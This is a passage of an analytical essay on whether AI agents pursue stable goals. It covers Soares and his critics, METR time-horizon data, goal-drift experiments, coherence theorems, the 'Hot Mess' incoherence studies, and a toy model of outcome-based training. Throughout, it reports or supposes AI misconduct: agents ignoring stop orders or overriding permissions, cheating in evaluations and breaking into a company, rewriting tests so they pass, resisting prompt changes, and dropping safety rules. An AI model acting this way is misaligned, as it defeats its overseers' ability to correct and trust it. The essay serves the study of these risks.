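This answer saves the title's claim but weakens Soares's reply. If wanting what the prompt specifies counts as wanting, the obedience of prompted language models was already weak evidence in 2023. If it doesn't count, the ability to do long tasks doesn't guarantee the kind of wanting that matters. Either way, Soares's case that aiming is hard has to rest mostly on his separate claim that the target probably won't be the intended one.

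Greenblatt said his objection would fail if developers did a lot of reinforcement learning and the agents got most of their power from it, rather than from imitating people or from programs that people had designed. Developers have since moved in that direction, so the agents of 2023 can't settle the question.

### Byrnes's three ways out

Byrnes thought that nothing in Soares's post proves that disaster must follow, and he listed three fairly well-known ways in which it might not.

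An AI might want to achieve a distant goal and also want to act with integrity and be helpful, as people can. If the wish to be helpful is strong enough, the AI will act on it whenever the two conflict. Suppose, using the invented figures for the test suite, that this wish takes 0.5 off the score of any action that overrides a person. Using the password now scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, which is worse than 0.4 for asking, so the agent asks. But continuing to work in the background also scores 0.3, and stopping scores 0, so the agent still ignores the order to stop. It obeys only if the penalty exceeds 0.8. An agent could therefore respect permissions for months and disobey only when obeying means giving up the goal altogether.

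The AI's wanting might instead work so that betrayal never looks attractive to it, even in situations unlike its training. Byrnes's example is process-based supervision, in which people judge the steps rather than the eventual result, much as in Greenblatt's six-month project. Byrnes thinks this is sound in principle but doubts that it is practical.

People could also decline to build AIs that pursue distant goals on their own. If the programmer has to approve every command, the agent can't use the password unless she lets it. Byrnes grants that economic pressure works against this choice.

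### How long the tasks have become

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that agents can manage. It contracts skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, records how long they take, and then has agents attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve that can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the predicted chance of success is one half. In January, METR (2026) published new estimates using a larger set of tasks.

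| Model | 50% time horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170–729 |

By these figures, the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. The confidence intervals are wide. METR had measured how long humans take on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In March it corrected a mistake in its statistical method, so later values aren't strictly comparable with those in the table.

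By May, METR had added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a time horizon of 16 hours or more. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure is best read as a lower bound. METR published its newest evaluations, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a press account that cites The Information, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have a time horizon of about a human work week, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. He adds that the models still fell short of people on work that requires judgement.

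Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such numbers greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. Benchmark tasks have to be ones a computer can score, which favors tidy tasks. He argues that the length of real research tasks that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. A Russian-language report on OpenAI's data, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), puts success at 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and at 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over. Naam seems right that the benchmark numbers exaggerate what agents can do, since a 50% horizon of a week on METR's tasks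 is far from 35% success on real research tasks of four to eight hours. But success on real work has also risen quickly.

None of this measures persistence directly. METR points out that a time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an agent works on it, and that agents often take fewer steps than people because they can write a program in one go. An agent could therefore finish a two-hour task without having to recover from any setbacks. But METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task. Its typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. That is close to what Soares had in mind, so longer horizons are at least indirect evidence that agents have become better at returning to a target.

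### Experiments on goal drift

Researchers have also tested agents directly for goal drift, the tendency to move away from the objective in their instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) set the agent's goal, either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received emails from dissatisfied stakeholders and news articles that pushed toward the opposite goal but never directly ordered it to switch. The drift score compared the agent's choices with and without this pressure. If the agent put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, the score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

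All four models drifted. When the prompt simply stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Drift nearly disappeared when the prompt added that this was the agent's only goal. The more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, improved relatively more with the firmer wording than the weaker models did, which fits Christiano's view that the prompt supplies much of the target.

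Arike and colleagues also tested whether an agent could follow a temporary goal and then return to its main one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this well even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. It never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell old ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. To see why, the researchers replaced the agent's own earlier actions with random strings. Agents with more random strings in their history drifted more, which suggests that agents drift partly by copying the patterns in their recent history. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers consider the result only suggestive.

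Newer models drifted less from their goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulation with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the firm version of the prompt. Over 30 steps of pressure, every model except the old GPT-4o mini showed essentially no drift. The researchers then had GPT-4o mini run the fund badly for 30 steps and gave its history to a newer model, which ran the fund for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had both resisted the pressure, continued the bad investments. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal in the prompt. Some others seemed to know the right goal but didn't pursue it effectively.

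In another test, the same model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to profit, although the version of Claude that reasons at length before it acts usually switched. Soares's obstacle-remover would also keep to its old goal after new orders, but so would an agent that merely continues an established pattern, and the researchers had changed the prompt without sending a new message. In this experiment, the GPT models were both the hardest to push off a goal and among the easiest to redirect by changing the instructions. Menon and colleagues warn that drift-resistant agents might also lack corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction, but the GPT models give little sign of that problem.

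They also tested a simulated hospital emergency room, where the prompt told the agent to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, and the agent received messages urging it to go by medical need. Most of the recent models kept sorting mainly by insurance. This is strong evidence of obedience to a chosen goal, "whatever that goal is", even when it conflicts with kindness. However, some models may have recognised that they were being tested, and the simulation has only two goals, with the right action nearly always clear.

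### Whose target it is

These measurements support Soares's prediction that persistence would grow along with the ability to do long tasks. The comparison is imperfect, because Arike and colleagues' simulation was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2025, and the newest models that Menon and colleagues tested also date from that year. None of these experiments measured drift over a task that takes a person a week.

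Some of the persistence comes from the program around the model. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), most agent systems now break a goal into smaller steps and prompt the agent to continue if it tries to finish before meeting the goal. These checks still miss drift, because it builds up from actions that each look reasonable. The outside prompting fits Greenblatt's picture of a worker whom somebody else keeps redirecting, although Soares could answer that he was talking about the behaviour of the whole system.

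The target in these experiments comes mostly from the operator's instructions and partly from training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) describes tests in which coding agents had to add features to a program while following a constraint in the system prompt, which comments planted in the code urged them to break. The agents broke constraints much more readily when the constraints went against security or privacy than when they protected it. Developers train models to value security and privacy, so the agents were probably still pursuing something their developers chose, instead of what the operator asked for. The developer might therefore consider the aiming successful, even though the operator would see a failure to follow instructions.

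Other behaviour is harder to trace to anyone's intention. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent program. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Agents like these pursue a score past obstacles their designers intended, as one would expect from Soares's separate claim. METR notes that an evaluation's prompts can also affect how often models cheat, so the rate reflects more than the model's goals.

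The drift experiments show that the more capable language-model agents hold firmly to a goal within a task, so a defender of the reply can no longer say that such agents don't persist. A narrower difference from the systems that worry Soares remains, because these agents usually take up a different goal when somebody rewrites the prompt.

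## Whether language models have coherent goals, and whether that matters

Defenders of the reply can say that an agent whose goal changes with its prompt isn't coherent, because no single stable set of goals describes what it does across prompts. Coherence has a more exact meaning in decision theory, and an old argument connects it to competence.

### Money pumps

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay up to $2 for each improvement. It starts with C and $100. A dealer offers it B for C and $1, then A for B and $1, then C for A and $1. The agent accepts each trade and ends up with C again and $97. After 33 rounds of this, which philosophers call a money pump, it has C and $1.

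A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. No utility function fits an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, because it would need U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A), which is impossible. An agent with a finite list of outcomes has a utility function if its preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Transitivity means that if it prefers x to y and y to z, it prefers x to z. If its preferences also meet some conditions about gambles, the agent acts as though it were maximizing expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities.

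Yudkowsky argues in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that an agent whose choices fit no utility function is wasting something it wants. For example, an agent with circular preferences can be led to pay for a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with. A sufficiently competent agent would avoid such waste, so to an observer it would look as if it had one consistent set of goals. This fits what Soares expects of a full superintelligence.

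Rohin Shah, who now works at Google DeepMind, replied in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that the argument proves much less than it seems to. A robot that does nothing but twitch maximizes a function that assigns 1 to every history of the universe in which it twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to every other history. Nobody would say that the robot was pursuing a goal. Similarly, the pumped agent maximizes a function that rewards making the dealer's trades. Losing $99 is a mistake only if the agent cares how much money it ends up with, so Yudkowsky's argument needs an agent that already has preferences about outcomes. Yudkowsky's defenders can plausibly say that people will build such agents because they want results, but then the goals come from what people choose to build rather than from the mathematics.

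The philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged a different step in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). The theorems people usually cite assume completeness, he argues, and don't show that an agent without it must lose out. Suppose an agent has job A and has no preference between A and a very different job B, or between B and A⁻, which is job A with $1,000 less pay. It does prefer A to A⁻. It might swap A for B and then B for A⁻, and so end up with a worse version of what it started with. But it can avoid this by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up A, it refuses A⁻ and keeps B. Its preferences remain incomplete, and nobody can money-pump it. One can object that the agent now acts as if it preferred B to A⁻, but it does so only after turning down A, so no fixed ranking of the three jobs describes its behavior.

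Given these objections, Yudkowsky's argument is a reasonable guess about pressures on agents that want outcomes, but it doesn't prove that competence brings coherence. So it doesn't establish the reply's second premise, that bringing about hard, distant outcomes takes a fairly stable set of goals. That premise may well be true, but it needs evidence about real systems.

### What models choose when they have to choose

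Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have coherent preferences by asking them. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then gave 23 models pairs of these and required each model to answer "A" or "B". They asked in both orders and sampled repeatedly, so the data are the probabilities with which a model picks each option. To these they fitted a random-utility model, in which the utility of each outcome o varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ(o) with variance σ²(o):

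P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If the means are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.18, the fraction is 0.6 / 0.6 = 1, and the model should pick x about 84% of the time. The more accurately a single set of means and variances predicts choices that the researchers left out of the fit, the more coherent the preferences are.

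The fit improved as models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues also drew triples of outcomes and checked them for cycles like the one in the money pump. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. The rate for the largest models was below 1%. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

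No developer would have chosen some of these preferences. GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and they placed the model's own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If these are real goals, they contradict the claim that language models lack coherent goals, and they also show a small failure to aim the model as its developers intended.

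Thornley's argument points to a limit of this method, since a model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't express the absence of a preference. Mazeika and colleagues treat growing decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but acknowledge that decisive answers could be arbitrary. The low rate of cycles makes this unlikely, but it doesn't show that the preferences affect anything except answers to questions about preferences.

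Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for such an effect. They repeated the fitting procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they had the same models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked high in one version and low in the other. Three AI judges compared the entries without seeing either promise.

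| What differed between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked prize against low-ranked prize | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize against no prize | 40.5% |

The models could clearly write better or worse depending on the prompt, but offering prizes they claimed to prefer did not improve their writing. Many of the prizes were lives saved in one country or another, and a model might have tried equally hard for both, but that can't be the whole explanation because the models also wrote no better for a preferred prize than for no prize. A model might also give little weight to a promise it takes to be fictional, though the models did write worse when the imaginary prize was harmful. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferences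 motivate a model in other tasks, and the experiment supports this for writing tasks. They did not test long agentic tasks, where a preference would have many more chances to influence a model's behavior.

Coherence also weakens when researchers ask models for amounts instead of rankings. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had models estimate how much a person would pay for various things, and no single utility function reproduced the answers faithfully. Suppose a model judges that someone would pay $20 for one item, $30 for another, and $15 to exchange the first for the second. An agent that shopped on these judgements could spend $35 to get something it valued at $30. The study's judgements are about another person's preferences, so they aren't direct evidence about the model's own, but they do show that an agent built on a language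 model can be open to a money pump even if its simple choices contain almost no cycles.

### Measuring goal-directedness

A utility function that fits a model's choices doesn't show that the model acts to bring anything about. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure based on a suggestion by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that it makes sense to attribute goals to something when doing so helps to predict it. They ask how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a utility function U than by guessing at random. For a single decision d among n options in situation s, where U(d, s) is the expected utility of the decision, the measure is

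MEG = max over β of E[ log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ]

π_β(d | s) = exp(β U(d, s)) / Σ_d′ exp(β U(d′, s))

The number β measures how reliably the imagined agent picks the better option, from random choice at β = 0 to perfect choice as β goes to infinity. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and walks toward it 80% of the time. The best-fitting imagined agent does so at the same rate. The average log-probability of its predictions is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 for guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always walked toward the cheese would score 0.69.

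MacDermott and colleagues address Shah's problem. With a flexible enough set of utility functions, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation counts as maximally goal-directed toward its own actions. They avoid this by measuring goals about things the actions affect, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. They note that scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little for the same reason, since the text is its action. Someone has to choose which effects to measure, and a system may have a goal that nobody thought to include.

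In one of their experiments, agents moved perfectly toward a target on a small grid beside a cliff. When they made the target area bigger, the agents' goal-directedness with respect to it fell, because more ways of moving would now have reached it. Success at something easy is weak evidence of a goal, even when the agent is doing its best. Most of what people ask chat models to do has many acceptable answers, so an observer can learn little from a good answer about whether the model is aiming at anything.

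Google DeepMind's Tom Everitt, who also worked on that paper, and his colleagues later separated goal-directedness from ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define it as

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

Suppose two blocks picked at random make a 15 cm tower on average, and a model that measures blocks well enough to build an 18 cm tower builds one of 17 cm. Its score is 2/3. To estimate what each model could do, the researchers tested it on each part of a task separately, then simulated an agent that did every part as well as the model had.

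They tested eight models in March and April 2025 on stacking tasks with three to five blocks. Height measurements were noisy, so a careful agent would measure each block several times. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each one only once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell short of its full abilities.

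The models ranked in much the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly general about each model. A model with a low score may still have goals, though. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short, which would compete with careful measurement. The models are also old, and the researchers had to leave out the reasoning models of the time because they often made up the environment's responses. A 2026 study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combines behavioural tests with an examination of the networks' internal representations, partly because a system with the wrong goal might behave well for strategic reasons.

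### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Another way to look for goals is to study a model's mistakes, which should be consistent if it pursues the wrong goal and scattered if it has no firm goal. In a 2023 essay, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher now at Anthropic, proposed that smarter entities tend to be less coherent. He noted that fears about misaligned superintelligence assume extreme coherence, whereas humans, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, are "a hot mess" of inconsistent behaviour and changing objectives.

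Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, of whom Sohl-Dickstein is one, turned this into a measurement. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error in two:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. For coding tasks, the paper records which of a program's tests each attempt passes and compares the result with passing them all. A test that the model passes with probability p contributes 1 − p to the error, of which (1 − p)² is squared bias and p(1 − p) is variance. The table below applies this to three invented agents, each working on a program with ten tests.

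| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same two tests | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails each test at random 20% of the time | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| Deliberately breaks one random test each run | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Among the Qwen3 models, error-incoherence fell with model size on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. The researchers conclude that advanced AIs' failures at complex tasks will probably not look like pursuit of a stable goal.

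Critics soon objected, including RobertM, who complained in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the researchers slide between their technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word. The table supports his complaint. The first agent scores as perfectly coherent, but it may just not know how to write two pieces of the program. The third always aims at sabotage, yet it scores as the least coherent of the three. An agent that wants an outcome in Soares's behaviourist sense may pursue it in a different way each time, so a measure of how scattered its errors are can miss the wanting completely if the researchers haven't guessed which outcome it wants.

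Agents can become less coherent in one sense even as METR's time horizons lengthen, though a commenter under RobertM's post found that suggestion absurd. Hägele and colleagues measured error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Suppose a model's error falls from 0.4, half of it variance, to 0.1, of which 0.08 is variance. The variance has fallen from 0.2 to 0.08, so the model is steadier than before, yet its error-incoherence has risen from 50% to 80%. A rise in error-incoherence therefore does not mean a general loss of purpose.

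*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the main experiment doesn't settle the conclusion, because it only shows that errors are more scattered on questions with longer reasoning. As Hägele and colleagues say, longer reasoning usually means a harder question. They dealt with this partly by comparing runs on the same question, and found that runs longer than the median were substantially more incoherent than shorter ones, though about as accurate. But a run may be long because the model's reasoning has gone wrong. When the researchers raised the amount of reasoning a model could use, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning therefore seems to be at least partly a symptom of whatever scatters the answers.

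Long agentic runs give similar results without relying on the disputed measure. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes results from Vending-Bench, where an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns didn't clearly coincide with the model's context window filling up, so running out of memory probably doesn't explain them. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) analysed more than 3,100 agent runs and found that faulty planning and forgetting accounted for more of the failures as tasks grew longer. It concludes that better models alone are unlikely to fix this. Forgetting and poor planning are different faults with different remedies, which supports the complaint in *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure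 modes* that a single number for incoherence hides too much.

### Incoherence doesn't put a model outside Soares's claim

The evidence on coherence is therefore mixed. Larger models answer questions about their preferences very consistently, but the preferences didn't motivate them in the one careful test, and many of their failures look erratic. On Soares's account, a defender of the reply can't use this to show that chat models are the wrong kind of system. An incoherent language model is an example of the tangled first minds he described, so incoherence alone is no reason to set its behaviour aside.

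Soares's post for MIRI suggests two better reasons to discount chat models. The first is that a chat model that drafts emails lacks the power to force the future into a narrow range of outcomes. The second is that the trouble he predicts arrives when a mind reflects on its own conflicts and resolves them, which a chat model in ordinary use hardly does. It can reason about a conflict between two of its rules, but its weights stay the same when the conversation ends, and the next conversation starts with the same conflicts unless the product has saved some notes. Observers could check whether either reason applies to a new system by asking what it can bring about despite obstacles and whether its own reflection changes what it pursues afterwards.

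It also matters whether models become coherent before they are strong enough to refuse correction. If they do, developers will have a chance to examine their goals and correct them. Some work on preferences suggests this could happen. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more coherent preferences. They also rewrote one model's preferences to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in scenarios outside the training data. Larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their own values changed, though Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show present models resisting changes. Zhou and Ackerman's result is a reason for caution about both findings. If stated preferences don't guide behaviour, rewriting them may have little effect, and a stated dislike of being changed may be weak evidence that a model would resist it.

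### If failures are mostly erratic

Sohl-Dickstein expects harm from AI to resemble industrial accidents more often than a takeover by one AI with the wrong goal. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reports his suggestion that the capability an entity applies to an objective is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. A system can therefore apply more capability to an objective even as it becomes less coherent. For example, a system with a capability of 40 that uses 60% of it coherently applies 24, while a system with a capability of 100 that uses 30% applies 30. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argued that a system good enough at achieving outcomes is dangerous whether or not it is a hot mess. Humans are inconsistent, but they deliberately build helicopters and roads and are very capable of changing the world.

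Erratic failures are easier to reduce than systematic ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers over several attempts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts and the bias stayed the same. If a model has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16 on some question, averaging eight attempts cuts the variance to 0.02 and the total error from 0.20 to 0.06, two-thirds of which is bias. Developers who add checks and repeated attempts to an agent will mostly remove the erratic errors, so a growing share of the remaining errors will be ones that all the attempts have in common. A finding that raw models fail erratically is therefore weaker evidence about how the finished products people use will fail.

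Averaging over runs also doesn't work for an action that nobody can undo. If an agent deletes a database in one run out of a thousand, its behavior in the other 999 doesn't bring the data back. A lapse can also remove an agent's restraints without making it less capable. *The Horizon Gap* describes agents that compress their history to save space and keep only what seems relevant to the task. A safety rule from the start of the run may not come up for hours, so the compression drops it, and the agent goes on working just as capably without it.

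This pattern is mildly encouraging for aimability. Low bias means that a model's behaviour is centred near the target its developers set, even if single attempts miss. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. If strong optimizers developed in the same way, aiming them at a goal would be easier than making them pursue it reliably.

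In that experiment, however, the researchers could specify the target exactly, and the other tasks they used to measure bias had answers or tests that determined what counted as success. Outside such tasks, part of the bias can come from a mismatch between what developers reward and what they intend. Hägele and colleagues think this mismatch was negligible in their experiments, but they worry that where the training objective is poorly specified, it will cause most of the error as models get better at everything else.

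## Learning by imitation and learning from outcomes

A gap between what developers reward and what they intend should do less harm if a model learned mostly by copying people, because people's examples reflect many unstated intentions. Byrnes builds his case on this idea. He thinks chat models are pleasant because they learned by imitation, and that training on results will gradually remove that pleasantness. If he is right, the reply has a principled basis, because knowing how a system got its abilities helps us judge how much weight to give its good behaviour.

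### Two ways to adjust a network

Training changes a network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Write θ for all the weights together and p_θ for the probabilities that the network gives with those weights. In imitative learning, somebody has already written the next token, xₜ, and each step of training makes that token a little more likely:

θ ← θ + η ∇ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

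The part beginning with ∇ is the direction of the weight change that raises log p fastest, and η is a small number that sets the step size. A network that gave the written token a probability of 0.2 has a loss of −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.6 at that position, compared with about 0.2 for a probability of 0.8.

In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the network writes a whole attempt y at a problem c, and an automatic check gives the attempt a score R. The simplest version of the update is

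θ ← θ + η (R − b) ∇ log p_θ(y | c)

Here b is the average score on problems like this one. If a solved problem scores 1, a failed one scores 0, and the model usually solves half of them, then b is 0.5. A successful attempt gets a weight of +0.5, which makes everything in it more likely, and a failed attempt gets −0.5, which makes everything in it less likely.

The formulas look almost the same, but in imitative learning a person wrote the text that training makes more likely. In learning from outcomes, the model wrote the text, and training makes it more or less likely depending on the score. The same score applies to every token in the attempt, so if a successful attempt is 5,000 tokens long, a clever step, a pointless detour and a line that switched off one of the tests all get +0.5.

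Post-training on example answers that developers write is imitation too. RLHF is a mixture, since the model writes the text but a network that predicts human judgement scores it. In a 2026 interview with Liron, host of the podcast Doom Debates, Byrnes compared pretraining to a flood of data and outcome-based training to a trickle. A network learns much more from the correct next token than from a good-or-bad verdict on five minutes of work.

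### How a shortcut can take over

Suppose a coding model attempts problems in three ways. In 60% of attempts it uses the method its developers intended, which passes the tests half the time. In 2% it uses a shortcut that always passes, such as rewriting the tests. In the other 38% it uses a method that never passes. After each round, training multiplies each method's share by its pass rate and rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

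| Round | Intended method | Shortcut | Attempts that pass | Attempts that pass by the intended method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 2% | 32% | 30% |
| 1 | 94% | 6% | 53% | 47% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 56% | 44% |
| 3 | 79% | 21% | 61% | 39% |
| 4 | 65% | 35% | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 48% | 52% | 76% | 24% |

The shortcut becomes more common than the intended method after five rounds. A developer who watches only the pass rate sees an improvement every round, but the intended method is most common after one round and ends up rarer than it was at the start.

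Making the shortcut rarer doesn't help much. If it starts at 0.02% of attempts instead of 2%, it still takes over after twelve rounds. Better ability at the real task helps more. If the intended method passes 90% of the time, the shortcut takes over only after 33 rounds. A better check helps most, because a shortcut that fails the tests more than half the time never takes over.

This toy example doesn't represent any real training run, where models get better at the intended method as they practise, changing one behaviour affects others, and developers repair checks they notice models exploiting. It is useful for separating the head start that imitation gives the intended method from the difference in pass rates, which training compounds every round.

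### Where Byrnes thinks the abilities come from

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes notes that random actions never produce a difficult proof or a successful company, so an AI's success at either needs an explanation. He says only two explanations work in practice. One is consequentialism, or planning for a result that the AI wants, and the other is imitation of what a skilled person would do in a similar situation. He thinks today's language models get nearly all of their abilities by imitation.

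*Foom & Doom 2* illustrates this with figures it calls "somewhat-made-up" for the chance that a model writes a correct proof of a hard theorem. The last column here converts them into bits, where each bit is a doubling of the chance.

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| After RLHF or similar | 1% | 3.3 |
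| After outcome-based reinforcement learning | 30% | 4.9 |

On these figures, pretraining supplies about 95% of the doublings. Byrnes puts it at 99%, but he doesn't think the exact number matters much. He told Liron about a paper that supports this, which found that when an outcome-trained model gets the right answer, the model it started from can usually find that answer too if it tries a thousand times, equivalent to about ten bits of selection. He isn't sure how much to trust research from outside the big laboratories. He described current practice as "sprinkling a little bit of consequentialism on top" of imitation, and agreed when Liron called this a thin layer.

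Byrnes may well be right about abilities, but that doesn't show that the thin layer added in the last stage of training has little effect on conduct. In the toy model, the shortcut began thirty times rarer than the intended method, so it needed a thirtyfold relative gain, or 4.9 bits, to catch up. Byrnes credits exactly that much to the last stage of training. If pretraining has already taught a model both an honest and a dishonest method, a thin layer is enough to change which one people see.

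### Why imitation makes niceness informative

Byrnes finds it odd that pretraining turns an observation directly into a behaviour. When the next letter in the training text is "a", the network becomes more likely to write "a" itself, without wanting to copy. Human imitation depends on what the imitator wants. Someone who sees another person skateboarding may take it up if they admire that person, or avoid it if they despise them.

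He contrasts this with an agent that has no social instincts and learns only from reward. The agent sees Ahmed stand in a queue and get ice cream a few minutes later. It learns that queues lead to ice cream, and it will join the queue if it already wants ice cream. It treats Ahmed's decency only as a fact about the world, and does not come to want to be like him or to wait its turn politely.

This is why he accepts that Claude's niceness is some evidence about current models. He says the same about Google's Gemini in an earlier essay, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He doesn't extend this to more powerful future systems, since he thinks we can infer a kind disposition from kind words only because of where the words came from.

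Post-training then changes the mixture. Suppose that after pretraining 50% of a model's behaviour is niceness that would last, 5% is niceness that would end in betrayal, and 45% is grumpy or incoherent. RLHF removes the grumpy and incoherent behaviour, leaving 91% lasting niceness and 9% niceness that would end in betrayal. The ratio is still ten to one, since the raters can't tell the two kinds apart. Byrnes thinks outcome-based training shifts this ratio toward betrayal, because it rewards success by any available means. He imagines a tradeoff in which developers gain competence but lose trustworthiness. Better training environments would reduce the loss, but he doesn't know whether anyone can eliminate it.

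This drawback matters most for systems that go far beyond what people already know. He imagines a sealed box in which millions of language models run for thousands of years with no new text from outside, and asks whether they would invent new sciences as people did. They would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. Errors would pile up if they kept whatever seemed right, but if they kept what worked, the influence of the original human text would fade over the centuries until nearly everything in the models had come from selection for results.

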